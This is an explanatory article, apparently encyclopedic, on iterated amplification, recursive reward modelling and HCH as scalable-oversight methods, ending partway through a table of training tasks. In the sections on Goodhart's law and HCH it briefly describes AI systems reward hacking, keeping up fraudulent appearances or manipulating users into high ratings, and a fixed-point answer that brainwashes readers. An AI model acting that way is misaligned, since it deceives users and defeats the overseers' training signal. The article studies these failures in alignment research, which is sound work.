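# Iterated distillation and amplification, and recursive reward modelling

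## Why training needs judgements that people cannot make

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) and recursive reward modelling are two proposals for training AI systems on tasks whose results no person can judge unaided. Methods for supervising AI systems on such tasks are known as scalable oversight. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sets out IDA, based on work at the AI company OpenAI. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), published a month later by a group mostly at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, sets out recursive reward modelling. In both schemes, a person hands parts of the work to AI assistants from earlier rounds of training, and their joint judgement trains the next system. The overseer is the person, alone or with such assistants, whose judgement trains the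 system.

### Where a training signal comes from

A machine-learning model improves through many small adjustments towards whatever scores well. The labels, demonstrations or rewards it learns from are called the training signal. *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (Christiano and Amodei, 2018), OpenAI's public announcement of IDA, notes that formal theory usually takes this signal for granted, but in practice it has to come from somewhere.

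Christiano and colleagues sort tasks by where that somewhere is. Some tasks have an algorithmic signal: a short program can tell who won a game of Go. Others need a human one. People label photographs, steer a robot by remote control so that it can copy them, or rate what it did on its own. That leaves the tasks "beyond human scale", where one person can neither do the work nor make enough sense of it to judge how well an AI system did it. Economic policy is an example, and so is the security of a large computer network. The paper's examples fall out like this:

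| | Algorithmic signal | Human signal | Beyond human scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from correct answers | Learning data structures | Classifying images | Long-term prediction |
| Learning from rewards | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

In the paper's worked example, a city has two designs for a public transport network and wants an AI system to pick the better one. The city could train the system to predict which design human judges would choose, but they may choose badly. It could train the system on how real networks fared in the long run, but each new data point would take ten years to arrive. A person can, however, break the question into smaller ones: which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with either. These can be broken down further. Judging usefulness means looking at particular routes and groups of passengers, and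 estimating construction cost means finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs.

Combining the answers requires value judgements, such as how much risk to accept or how to weigh present costs against future ones. Christiano and colleagues hope that the system will learn these judgements from how the person combines the answers. Their transit example is only an outline, so it cannot settle whether real problems can be divided this neatly.

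### Copying people, or rewarding results

Imitation learning trains a model to do what an expert would do. Trainers record the expert's choices in a set of situations and adjust the model until it predicts them. The model then behaves much as people do, which keeps it fairly safe but also limits what it can do.

In reinforcement learning, the model acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. Because it does not learn by copying people, it can find actions that no person would have shown it. Leike and colleagues give the example of move 37 by AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program. No human would have recommended the move, and it changed the course of the game.

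When no program can compute the reward, people can train a model to supply it. A person gives feedback on samples of an agent's behaviour, a reward model learns to predict that feedback, and the agent trains on the reward model's scores. This saves a lot of work, because an agent may need weeks of real-time play to learn a single Atari game, and nobody could rate every move. But the scores depend on the person's judgement of the samples. If the person can't tell a good transit plan from a bad one, the reward model will learn to give high scores to bad plans that the person mistakes for good ones.

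*Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Cotra, 2018), a guest post summarising Christiano's scheme, arranges training methods along a spectrum from broad to narrow. At the broad end, people reward a system according to how satisfied they are with the eventual consequences of its actions. The system can then find strategies nobody had thought of, including bad ones. At the narrow end, the system imitates people, or people reward each single choice for how reasonable it looks. Less can go wrong, but the system stays within the range of known human behaviour. IDA tries to solve the resulting problem of how to build an aligned system that is far more capable than the best humans, if people only know how to align systems that narrowly copy them.

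Even a narrow objective can be exploited. A reader of the post asked whether a system rewarded for reasonable-looking choices would engineer situations that make its choices look especially reasonable, like a villain who creates a public threat to be seen defeating it. One reply suggested rewarding each step by the change in how good the world looks to a person, V(s₁) − V(s₀), where V is the person's intuitive rating of a state. But over a whole run the intermediate terms cancel, leaving V at the end minus V at the start, which is the broad objective again. The proposed fix was to keep the time horizon short, so that people judge steps they can follow, rather than judging steps they don't understand by whatever consequences they happen to see. This probably limits the damage, but it gives up some of the reach that made reinforcement learning attractive.

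### Goodhart's law

When developers cannot get the right training signal, they tend to settle for a proxy, something easy to measure that usually goes along with what they want. Goodhart's law describes the problem with this: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Christiano and colleagues give the example of user satisfaction. It is easy to record and may well track long-term benefit to society, which is very hard to record. But a capable agent trained to maximise satisfaction may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

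The link between proxy and goal holds for ordinary behaviour, because that is where people noticed it. But an optimiser moves towards whatever behaviour scores highest, and the most extreme scores often come from behaviour that breaks the link. Leike and colleagues point to standard measures in machine learning, such as the BLEU score for translations and the inception score for generated images, which give degenerate results when a system optimises them directly. A stronger optimiser makes this worse, at least when the proxy score can rise without serving the goal.

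The problem is still current. In a November 2026 interview (summarised in Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano, by then head of the Alignment Research Center and newly on OpenAI's board, discussed it. He thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacks, in which a model gets a high score without doing the intended work, should help for the next few generations of models. But he doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence.

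### Search as the teacher

Both proposals need a better training signal than a person can give without help. A system that generates its own better signal had already worked in board games.

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, call their version expert iteration. It has two players. The apprentice is a neural network that names a move at once, by something like intuition. The expert is a tree search, a slow procedure that tries out many continuations before it chooses. Each round goes as follows:

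1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. The expert searches each position and picks a move.
3. A new apprentice trains to predict the expert's moves.
4. The expert starts using the new apprentice to decide which continuations deserve its time, and so becomes stronger.

In tests on Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a board, a network trained to copy plain tree search played about as well as the search, winning 87 of 162 games against it, so the only gain was speed. But when the same network guided the search, the combination won 97% of games against plain search. The network's evaluations slowed the search to about half speed, but plain search given twice as many simulations won only 56% of games against the original. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from combining the network with the search, and a later apprentice network can learn from this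 improved expert. How quickly play improves with each round depends on how much better the improved expert is than the apprentice, and on how much of that advantage the next apprentice learns.

DeepMind ran the same kind of loop on a much larger scale. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe AlphaZero, which started from random play and the rules of the game. Its network looks at a position and gives p, a probability for each move, and v, a forecast of the result. A tree search guided by p and v then produces its own move probabilities, π, which usually favour stronger moves. AlphaZero plays both sides this way until the rules settle the result z, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

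l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term gets smaller as the forecast approaches the real result. The middle term gets smaller as the network's instant move probabilities approach those from the slower search. The last term only discourages large parameters, and c sets how strongly.

In matches of 100 games, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. The same method worked for different games, but as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes, a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

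Christiano saw a template for alignment here before AlphaZero appeared. On 18 October 2017, DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor that played only Go, and described how each round improves the system a little and so yields better games to learn from. Christiano (2017) published *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* the next day. AlphaGo Zero picks a move with 1,600 steps of search, and training teaches the network to choose that move without searching. The loop could run outside games if the search were replaced with another way of getting better answers from many calls to a weak model. In IDA, amplification is the step in which a person and several copies of a model together answer a question better than one copy could. Distillation is the step in which a single model learns to give the amplified system's answers quickly.

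Tree search will not work as the replacement because it maximises a fixed objective, and maximising a simple goal in the real world runs into Goodhart's law. Christiano hoped that a policy with roughly good aims would keep them if it were simply given more time to think.

The analogy with AlphaZero also has a gap, which came up in the discussion under the post. A game of Go ends with a winner even if both sides move at random, and that result keeps the network from drifting away from reality. Open-ended questions have no equivalent result. Christiano and colleagues name this lack of an external objective as the key difference between IDA and expert iteration. In IDA, what counts as a good answer is implicit in how the person splits up questions and combines the replies. AlphaZero is strong evidence that the loop can produce large improvements when the rules decide every game, but much weaker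 evidence that it can do so when only a person's judgement keeps it from drifting.

### What the two proposals have to deliver

When a person's snap judgement isn't good enough to train on, both proposals aim at the oversight that the person would give with far more time and help. For IDA the ideal is HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), an imagined person who answers questions by consulting copies of themselves, who can consult further copies in turn. Recursive reward modelling applies a similar idea to evaluation, using agents trained on easier tasks to help the person judge an agent that is learning a harder one.

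The resulting system has to be aligned. In an interview with Filan (2021), Christiano explained this as the AI trying to do what you want it to do. A system can meet that definition and still make mistakes. Leike and colleagues ask for behaviour in accordance with the user's intentions, which looks like a stricter standard because a well-meant mistake would fail it.

The method also has to be competitive, meaning that it costs little more than an unsafe method and performs almost as well. Otherwise developers have a reason to use the unsafe one, and a safe method helps only if they use it. Cotra thinks it is reasonable to expect the finished system to be competitive, since it is just another learned model with an unusual training history, but leaves open how much training would cost.

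One commenter under *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* was more doubtful, giving a 5% chance that building an aligned general system by IDA would take at most twice as long as building an unaligned one, and a 30% chance that it would take at most ten times as long. These estimates assumed a narrow version of IDA that uses only supervised learning for distillation. The commenter reasoned that a search for the best system will probably find a better one than a search limited to systems people can trust. Christiano had put the chance that the basic strategy would eventually yield benign, state-of-the-art reinforcement learners at "perhaps as high as 50%". Neither person's estimates are based on an experiment, and they concern slightly different outcomes. The disagreement still matters, because if making systems safe always greatly reduces performance, better training methods won't be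 enough without rules that bind everyone.

### From approval to amplification

The idea predates its name. By 2016 Christiano had described approval-directed agents in a blog post about an AI called Arthur and a person called Hugh. Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur's decisions are only as good as the weaker of the two, because an action has to look good to both. To get around this, Christiano proposed starting with a simple agent and a simple overseer and strengthening them in parallel. ALBA, a more explicit scheme, built on this proposal. It learns a reward function from a trusted overseer, uses it to train an agent weaker than the overseer, and then amplifies that agent so that it can oversee the next.

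Cotra's guest post named the approach "Iterated Distillation and Amplification". The name was in use by 16 March 2018, when Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) cited it alongside ALBA in a commentary on Christiano's approach. MIRI (2018) published the commentary that May, with Christiano's replies.

Christiano and colleagues then published their paper in October 2018, shortening the name to iterated amplification. OpenAI announced it on 22 October as a very early-stage idea, tested only on toy algorithmic problems and not yet with a human overseer. In November, Leike and colleagues published recursive reward modelling as part of a wider research direction. They presented the direction as a list of what researchers would first have to find out, and warned readers not to treat it as a plan that would achieve alignment once carried out.

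## The ideal: a person who can consult copies of themselves

To train a model to match what a person would conclude with far more time and help, researchers need to define that conclusion. Christiano gave a definition in a January 2016 blog post, which he republished as *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). A person called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called this setup, HCH, the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, and added that it had plenty of problems.

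In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger describes HCH as a massive tree of humans consulting each other. He explains that if repeated amplification and distillation converge, they converge to HCH, because the model M then perfectly imitates a person who can consult M.

The original definition sets no limit on the size of the tree. A finite version needs a time limit t for each copy, a branching factor b (how many questions each copy may ask) and a depth d (how many levels of copies there are). If H(q) is Hugh's answer to question q after time t without help, then

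HCH(q, 1) = H(q)

HCH(q, d) = H(q; a₁, …, a_b), where aᵢ = HCH(qᵢ, d − 1)

Hugh chooses the subquestions q₁ to q_b himself and can wait for one answer before he decides what to ask next. His clock stops while he waits. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by the research organisation Ought, explains that if answers took real time to arrive, the time limit of the person at the top would also limit everyone below, and there would be little point in asking.

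### How the recursion ends

Richard Kennaway, commenting on Christiano's post, couldn't see how this would ever produce an answer. If the real Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, a perfect copy of Hugh must do the same, and so must the copy's copy.

Another commenter, Vaniver, agreed that some strategies fail in this way. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, he creates an endless chain of copies who never do any work. But he can answer the questions he is able to and split up the rest. Faced with a mathematical conjecture, Hugh might see that he could prove it if he had lemmas A, B and C, and ask about each one separately. The copy who gets A might need three smaller lemmas, and the copy who gets the first of those might simply prove it. Each copy then passes its proof back to the one who asked. Copies can also report that they made no progress, or pass down a record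 of the questions above them so that nobody asks the same question again.

Kennaway concluded from this that Hugh must only ask questions smaller than the one he is answering, by some measure that cannot keep shrinking forever. He then objected that the process only gives the answer Hugh would have reached unaided, but faster. That is roughly right, but it is a weak objection to an ideal meant to represent very long reflection, since Hugh might have needed a million years to reach the answer unaided.

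A call budget is a simple way to force questions to get smaller. In Ought's version, the whole tree may use at most n calls to a person. A copy who asks a question passes along part of his budget with it and gets back whatever the answer didn't use. The recursion therefore always ends, even if Hugh wastes his budget by repeating his own question.

Developers of AI agents have since run into the same problem. *LCM* (2026) describes a system that lets language-model agents hand work to sub-agents. An agent can give a sub-agent its entire task with an identical prompt. If each sub-agent does the same, no agent does the work. The developers therefore require each nested subtask to be strictly smaller than the task it came from. They exempt tasks that one agent splits between independent sub-agents, because these don't form a chain. They saw no runaway delegation in their tests, even without a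 fixed limit on how deeply agents could delegate.

### Why there can be several solutions

If questions do not have to get smaller, the definition may not determine a single answer. Suppose Hugh passes on a yes-or-no question unchanged and repeats the reply. A machine that answers "yes" fits the definition, and so does one that answers "no". If he instead always gives the opposite of the reply, no fixed answer fits, and the only consistent machine answers "yes" half the time.

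Christiano had worked through the mathematics in an earlier post, *Implementing our considered judgment*. There J is a function that answers questions, and R[J] is the function that returns what he would answer after a few days of work with J to consult. J reflects his considered judgement if J = R[J], which makes J a fixed point of R: further reflection changes nothing. Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists, provided that J can randomise its answers, but not that there is only one or that any of them is good.

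The definition works well in chess. To find out whether White can win from some position, Hugh asks about the position after each possible move. He can judge checkmates himself, so correct answers spread back from the end of the game to the beginning. But a game can return to an earlier position. If Hugh overlooks this, the questions form a loop, and he may accept any answer for a position that is really a draw.

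In a comment on *Humans Consulting HCH*, cousin_it raised a more worrying case. The machine might return a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer to every question, which would be a valid fixed point. Christiano agreed that there is a whole class of solutions if the questions don't shrink. He replied that if one of them is bad, someone has to rule it out, and that he wouldn't count on a training method to find the right one by itself.

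He had considered nearly the same case in the earlier post, where the answer to every question was a virus V. He thought such an extreme outcome unlikely, since Hugh can answer some questions directly and would hardly reply with a complicated virus. Milder versions worried him more, particularly when Hugh searches through huge numbers of possible answers and may find one that is persuasive but wrong. He hoped people could check their own reasoning closely enough to remove errors faster than new ones appear. If they couldn't, he would allow only questions that get smaller.

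A depth limit removes the self-supporting solutions because the copies at the bottom answer alone, and each level's answers determine what the level above concludes. But a copy at the bottom can still give a bad answer that every level above accepts, so even a unique solution may not be well-intentioned.

### Ten levels, ten questions, one day

The infinite tree gives little idea of what HCH could do, so cousin_it asked about the hardest problem that one particular finite tree could solve. This tree has ten levels, and each person in it has one day and may ask ten questions.

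The top level has one person, the next has ten, then a hundred, down to a billion at the tenth level:

1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ = (10¹⁰ − 1) / 9 = 1,111,111,111

At one day each, that is about 3 million person-years. Real people could finish in about ten days if everyone could send out all ten questions at once, but it would take the full 3 million years if everyone had to wait for each answer before asking the next.

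Christiano guessed that such a tree might be able to "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if people could also pass around pointers to stored material. He said that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it was less optimistic too, arguing that a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. He asked what the people at each level would spend their day doing, and Christiano did not answer under the post.

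The difficulty is that nobody works for longer than a day. Nine-tenths of the people are at the bottom of the tree, with nobody to ask. The person at the top also starts without calculus, and has to make sense of ten answers in that time. A physicist who spends years on a theory develops a feel for it, but here anything learned has to be passed on in written answers that a newcomer can use. Christiano's guess therefore depends on factored cognition, the hypothesis that complex thinking can be done as many small tasks, each with little context. Nobody has run a tree of anything like this size.

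The result also depends on who the person is. Christiano concedes that a four-year-old's considered judgement about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction. A four-year-old who could consult copies would still play terrible chess, whereas he thinks an adult would probably play perfectly. He suspects there is a threshold above which a person with copies may be able to work out anything a cleverer person could. An adult may be past it, because an adult thinks to ask "How should I approach this question?" and has time to use the answer. If there is no threshold, a cleverer person may see our considered judgement much as we see the child's.

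Another hard case is insight that a person can't explain. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* takes the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan as an example. Given a puzzle about house numbers, he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and the answer came to him. Later mathematicians have proved nearly all of his results step by step, but step-by-step reasoning might not have found them. The tree could instead try every candidate and check each one, leaving aside how much computation that would take. In a reply to the post, Wei Dai considered an AI theorem prover that reasons as Ramanujan did. HCH would presumably have to work out how the program operates and then reason in the same way, and Dai suspected that the effort this takes could grow much faster than the effort of running the program.

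### Weak and strong HCH

In the version described so far, each copy receives one written question and returns one written answer. Researchers now call this weak HCH. It is limited because everything a copy needs must fit into a question that a person can read in the time available. Ought gives the example of sorting a list of a million items, which no one could even read in the 15 minutes that Ought allows each worker.

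Strong HCH removes the bottleneck with pointers, which are references to material stored elsewhere. Hugh can ask a copy to summarise "the book at #1". The copy opens #1 and finds the first few sentences and a pointer to the rest, which it can pass to someone else without reading the text it refers to. A question can then refer to an unlimited amount of text while each person reads only a little.

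Strong HCH also allows longer exchanges. In weak HCH, a copy disappears once it has answered, but in strong HCH, Hugh keeps a pointer to the copy, which he can use to send it follow-up messages or pass on to others. A copy that remembers a thousand messages has in effect been thinking for far longer than one day, and could learn calculus, for example.

Ought's version never overwrites anything. If a copy called @1 answers a message, this creates a new copy, @2, which remembers the exchange, and @1 stays available as it was. This keeps the instructions simple, because each person only has to return whatever is most helpful to the copy that called them. If copies could change each other's stored material, a person would have to know who else relied on it.

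### What the tree could compute

Computer scientists sort problems into complexity classes by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the question. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) used these classes to compare ways of supervising AI. It modelled the person as an arbitrary algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Without help, this person can answer the questions in the class P. By checking an AI's answers, the person can reach NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to verify. If two AI systems argue in front of the person and both play perfectly, the person can reach PSPACE, the problems that need only a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take.

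Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* does the same for HCH. He assumes that the person can solve exactly the problems in P and can consult the model during training. He also assumes that the model may be arbitrarily powerful and reaches the best possible training score. A scheme "accesses" a class if the person has a polynomial-time strategy that makes such a model answer every problem in that class correctly, whether or not the person can verify the answers.

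In his first proof for weak HCH, the problem comes with a program that would solve it, and the copies run that program one step at a time. The first copy writes down the program's starting state. Each later copy carries out one step and passes the entire contents of the memory to the next, until the program stops. The copies then pass the result back up the line. Because every question contains the whole memory, this works only for programs that use little memory, so the proof shows that weak HCH can solve problems in PSPACE.

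A few days later, in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, Hubinger showed that his earlier estimate was too low. EXP contains the problems that a program can solve in exponentially many steps. Such a program may use far more memory than fits into a question, but Hugh can ask what a single memory cell x holds at step t. The numbers x and t may be enormous, but their digits still fit into a question. The answer depends only on a few facts about step t − 1, so Hugh asks about those. The questions go back one step at a time until step 0, where the answer is known.

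With pointers, one copy can pass the next a reference to the entire memory, and the next copy opens only the cell it needs. Strong HCH can then solve every problem in R, the class of problems that some program can solve in finite time.

| Class | What a program needs to solve the problem | Scheme that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| P | Polynomial time | Imitating one person |
| PSPACE | Polynomial memory | Debate |
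| EXP | Exponential time | Weak HCH, recursive reward modelling |
| R | Any finite time and memory | Strong HCH |

These are lower bounds, so a scheme might be more powerful than the table shows. But the trees in the proofs are enormous. In the EXP strategy, the depth equals the number of steps, so even with two questions per person, a program of 1,000 steps would need more than 10³⁰⁰ people, nearly all of them repeating others' work. If the depth may grow only polynomially, weak HCH cannot get beyond PSPACE, because a computer could work through the tree one branch at a time, keeping only the current branch in memory.

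Commenters under Hubinger's first post doubted that complexity classes describe what people can do, because the classes describe how a problem's difficulty grows with its size, whereas people have fixed limits. For example, multiplying a trillion numbers is in P but no person can do it, while small instances of problems thought to lie outside P are easy. One commenter also found these proofs less convincing than the one for debate, because they have people act out the steps of a machine, which nobody expects HCH to do in practice.

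Another commenter argued that if no physical machine can solve such problems at scale, no real model will reach the optimum that the proofs assume. Arguments that HCH is safe usually concern that same optimum, so they wouldn't show that a trained model is safe. Hubinger accepted most of this. He didn't think it was necessarily bad for the proposals, but it does mean that they need guarantees that also hold for models that fall short of the optimum. He regards the proofs as something like analogies for how powerful each scheme is in theory, which seems about as much as they can support.

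### Three readings of HCH

People who argue about HCH are often asking different things about it. Adam Shimi's *Epistemology of HCH* separates three readings.

HCH can be read as a philosophical definition of enlightened judgement. There are no enlightened judgements in nature to compare it with, so we can only check it against intuitions, for example that such a judgement should draw on many perspectives and shouldn't change without new information. Shimi mentions an argument by Joe Collman that challenges this reading. If Hugh cares greatly about the world, he may ignore a minor question and reply with something more valuable, such as a cure for a cancer, which might be admirable but wouldn't be an enlightened answer to the question.

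HCH can also be read as an intermediate alignment scheme, more concrete than a definition but less concrete than a training method. Shimi compares it with coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that an AI should do what people would want if they had all the facts, enough time and a good understanding of themselves. That idea sets a target without indicating how to build anything, whereas HCH at least has a structure to imitate. Researchers can therefore ask how closely a real system could approximate HCH and what that would require. This reading assumes that HCH is worth approximating.

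The complexity results belong to a third reading, which treats HCH as a model of computation. Proofs need a formal object, and formally defining what makes a person "reasonable" or "cooperative" is probably as hard as defining good judgement. The proofs therefore replace Hugh with an algorithm. The results can then show what the tree can compute, but they have no bearing on whether its judgement is wise.

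### Versions that could be built

Christiano also defined versions of HCH that a real learning algorithm could implement. In HCHᴾ, a prediction algorithm P predicts what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ. In max-HCHᴬ, a reinforcement learning algorithm A looks for the output that a person would rate most highly after consulting max-HCHᴬ. The difference is the same as between training a system to copy people and rewarding it for results, except that the person has help in both.

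HCHᴾ differs from P's prediction of HCH. To predict HCH, P would have to work out what an entire imaginary tree would conclude. HCHᴾ only requires P to predict one person who can consult P, and trainers can record what a real person says in that position. Christiano expects HCHᴾ to give worse predictions but to be easier to build.

Neither version can be more capable than the algorithm inside it. Christiano's intuition was that max-HCHᴬ can probably match its algorithm but HCHᴾ probably can't. He was unsure whether either would follow the person's judgement. Being more cautious about what they accept from the machine makes the system more likely to reflect the person's interests, but also less capable.

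*Implementing our considered judgment* contains an early recipe for the predicting version. The system keeps a log of questions and answers. When a new question arrives, it predicts the answer 99% of the time. The other 1% of the time, it picks a training question, a person spends a few days answering it with the predictor's help, and the result goes into the log. If the predictions are perfect, the predictor satisfies J = R[J].

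The choice of training questions matters a lot when the predictor is imperfect. If the questions are random strings, nearly all will be gibberish, and a predictor could be right 99.999% of the time while getting every meaningful question wrong. To fix this, Christiano proposed having the predictor also learn which subquestions people ask while working on other questions, and drawing the training questions from those.

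## How iterated amplification trains a model

Christiano's log, in which a model trains on answers that a person gave with the model's help, already contains the main idea of the 2018 algorithm. The published version also deals with two practical problems. A person is far too slow to answer the millions of questions that training needs, and filling in a whole tree of people is impractical for even one hard question.

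According to OpenAI's announcement, the person must be able to identify smaller pieces within a piece of a task, and to do the smallest pieces alone. For example, someone defending a computer network can ask separately about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and how the two might interact. One of the smallest pieces might be judging whether a single line in a log file looks suspicious, which they can do without help.

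In *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019) compare these abilities to the base case and the recursive step of a recursive algorithm. They sort tasks into classes T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, where people can do the tasks in T₀ directly and can split any task in Tₙ into tasks from Tₙ₋₁. A model that has learned both abilities can solve the tasks in T₁ by splitting them. It then trains on its own solutions until it can do these tasks without splitting, and can then solve the tasks in T₂ by splitting them into tasks from T₁.

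### The person and the copies

Christiano and colleagues call the person H and the model X. They write Amplifyᴴ(X) for the composite system, in which H answers a question with the help of several copies of X. It works like this:

1. H reads a question Q and thinks of a subquestion Q₁ that would help.
2. A copy of X answers it, which gives A₁ = X(Q₁).
3. H reads A₁ and chooses the next subquestion. This repeats until H has asked k subquestions, where k is a number fixed in advance.
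4. H writes the final answer A.

The transcript τ = (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Q_k, A_k, A) records this process. H wrote the subquestions and the final answer, and X answered the subquestions. Distillation uses only the first and last entries, training X to give the answer A to the question Q.

At the start, X answers at random, so Amplifyᴴ(X) is no better than H alone. But H can answer some questions without help, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then use X's answers to answer slightly harder questions, X learns those answers too, and so on. As X improves, H does less of the answering and more of the coordinating. Eventually H might ask X which subquestion would be useful.

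### A predictor in place of the person

If H had to take part in every example, training would take far too long. Christiano and colleagues therefore train another model, H′, on the transcripts to predict which subquestion H would ask next and what final answer H would give after seeing the replies. They expected H′ to need much less data than X, because H′ only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers.

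Training then consists of four processes:

1. H answers questions with the help of X, and the system stores the transcripts.
2. H′ trains to predict H's decisions in those transcripts.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with the help of X, which produces a large number of pairs (Q, A).
4. X trains on those pairs.

All four processes run at the same time. H has to keep recording transcripts throughout training because H′ must predict how H reacts to X's answers, and these keep changing. Early in training the answers are mostly nonsense, and a predictor trained only on H's reactions to them wouldn't learn how H reacts to useful ones.

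Training is continuous, with no clear boundaries between rounds, though it is convenient to describe it in rounds. In a comment printed in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), Christiano says that the iteration should happen in parallel with ordinary training and take exactly as long. X therefore learns from a target that changes as X improves. To steady the target, the researchers used a version of X as the assistant whose parameters were averaged over roughly the last thousand training batches. This seemed to make early experiments more stable without slowing them down much.

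### Why one split is enough

H splits each question only once per round, and the copies of X answer the subquestions directly. They can do this because X has already trained on answers produced by splitting easier questions, so each new split has the same effect as adding one more level to the tree.

Evans and colleagues use multiplication to show how IDA reduces the number of calls to the model. To work out 384 × 19, one can add 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, split each of these again, and continue down to single digits and multiplication by ten. If every question is broken down this far, the number of calls can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. With IDA, the model first learns small products, then slightly larger ones, so a large product never has to be broken down all the way.

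In the discussion under *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Christiano described this in terms of HCH. Only a constant number of the people in the tree exist at any time, and the network replaces all the others. He therefore didn't mind if a way of splitting questions was wasteful, with whole branches repeating each other's work. This waste might require more rounds, but he expected the network's ability to learn new things to be the main limit on speed.

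Splitting a task among copies doesn't need to be efficient within a round either. Christiano and colleagues argue that even if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, X still has something to learn from them. The gain only has to be larger than what distillation loses. The copies can also work one after another, which helps with tasks that a human team would find hard to divide.

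Training discards the subquestions after each round. X is trained only on the question and the final answer, so it can learn its own method of getting from one to the other, which may end up completely different from that of the tree of people it learned from. Christiano and colleagues consider this freedom important because solving the parts of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than looking at the problem as a whole.

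A single model can learn only so much. A small neural network cannot learn to multiply large integers in one step, even from millions of correct examples, and training on its own answers would generally make this harder. Evans and colleagues add that no model can compress every exponential tree into one call. They find AlphaZero somewhat encouraging because its network is still very strong without search, though far from perfect. As one remedy, they suggest using the quick model when it is likely to be right and the slower amplified system otherwise.

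### An example by hand

The simplest of the 2018 tasks is permutation powering. A permutation σ is a rule for rearranging a set of items, and σ(x) is the place where item x ends up. Applying the rule m times gives σᵐ(x). The model receives the permutation and must output σᵐ(x) for a given item x and a value of m up to 63.

H may look up a single application σ(x) and always gets the correct answer. Questions of this sort, which H can settle without X, are called primitive questions. For everything else, H halves the number of applications:

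σ²ᵐ(x) = σᵐ(σᵐ(x))

σ²ᵐ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵐ(σᵐ(x)))

With these two rules, each round doubles the range of powers that X can handle:

| Round | Powers that X learns | Example of a split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 3 | σ³(x) = σ(σ(σ(x))) |
| 2 | 4 to 7 | σ⁶(x) = σ³(σ³(x)) |
| 3 | 8 to 15 | σ¹³(x) = σ(σ⁶(σ⁶(x))) |
| 4 | 16 to 31 | σ²⁷(x) = σ(σ¹³(σ¹³(x))) |
| 5 | 32 to 63 | σ⁵⁴(x) = σ²⁷(σ²⁷(x)) |

For example, a permutation of eight items might send 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 8 and 8 back to 1, while rearranging 4, 6 and 7 among themselves. The question might be where item 1 ends up after 13 applications.

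In the first round, H can find σ³(1) with three lookups. 1 goes to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 2, so σ³(1) = 2. X learns to give such answers directly. In the second round, H wants σ⁶(1) and asks X for σ³(1), which is 2, and then for σ³(2), which is 3. So σ⁶(1) = 3, and X learns to give this kind of answer too. In the third round, H asks X for σ⁶(1) and gets 3, asks for σ⁶(3) and gets 5, and looks up σ(5), which is 2, the answer to the original question.

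H asked three questions in that last step. Applying the rules until only lookups remained would have taken 13 lookups, and σ⁶³ would take 63, but with a trained X, H needs at most three questions for any power.

The example also shows how X might reach the answer another way. Items 1, 3, 5, 2 and 8 form a cycle of length five, so ten applications return item 1 to where it started, and only the remaining three matter. A network that detected such cycles could answer without halving anything, even though H never mentioned them.

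The actual training mixed all the powers together from the start. For each question, the researchers picked one of the five ranges at random and then a power within it, so that X got plenty of practice at every level. If they had picked evenly from all the powers between 2 and 63, only about 3% of the questions would have been about squaring and cubing, which the higher powers depend on.

As expected, the amplified system quickly became almost perfect at squaring and cubing, because it doesn't need X for those. Its accuracy on higher powers rose later, one range after another. X was always somewhat less accurate than the amplified system it was copying. The amplified system was slightly less accurate at each new level than X was at the level below, since it needed several correct answers from X to produce one of its own.

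### The five tasks

Christiano and colleagues trained a separate model on each of five such tasks. The tasks all have known algorithms, but OpenAI said it was pretending not to know them. A short hand-written program served as H instead of a person. The last column shows how often this program was called during training.

| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
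| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable that other variables define? | Find the values of the two variables in its definition | 6,000 |
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after m applications? | Apply half the number, twice | 7,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that match a pattern with blanks? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two results | 10,000 |
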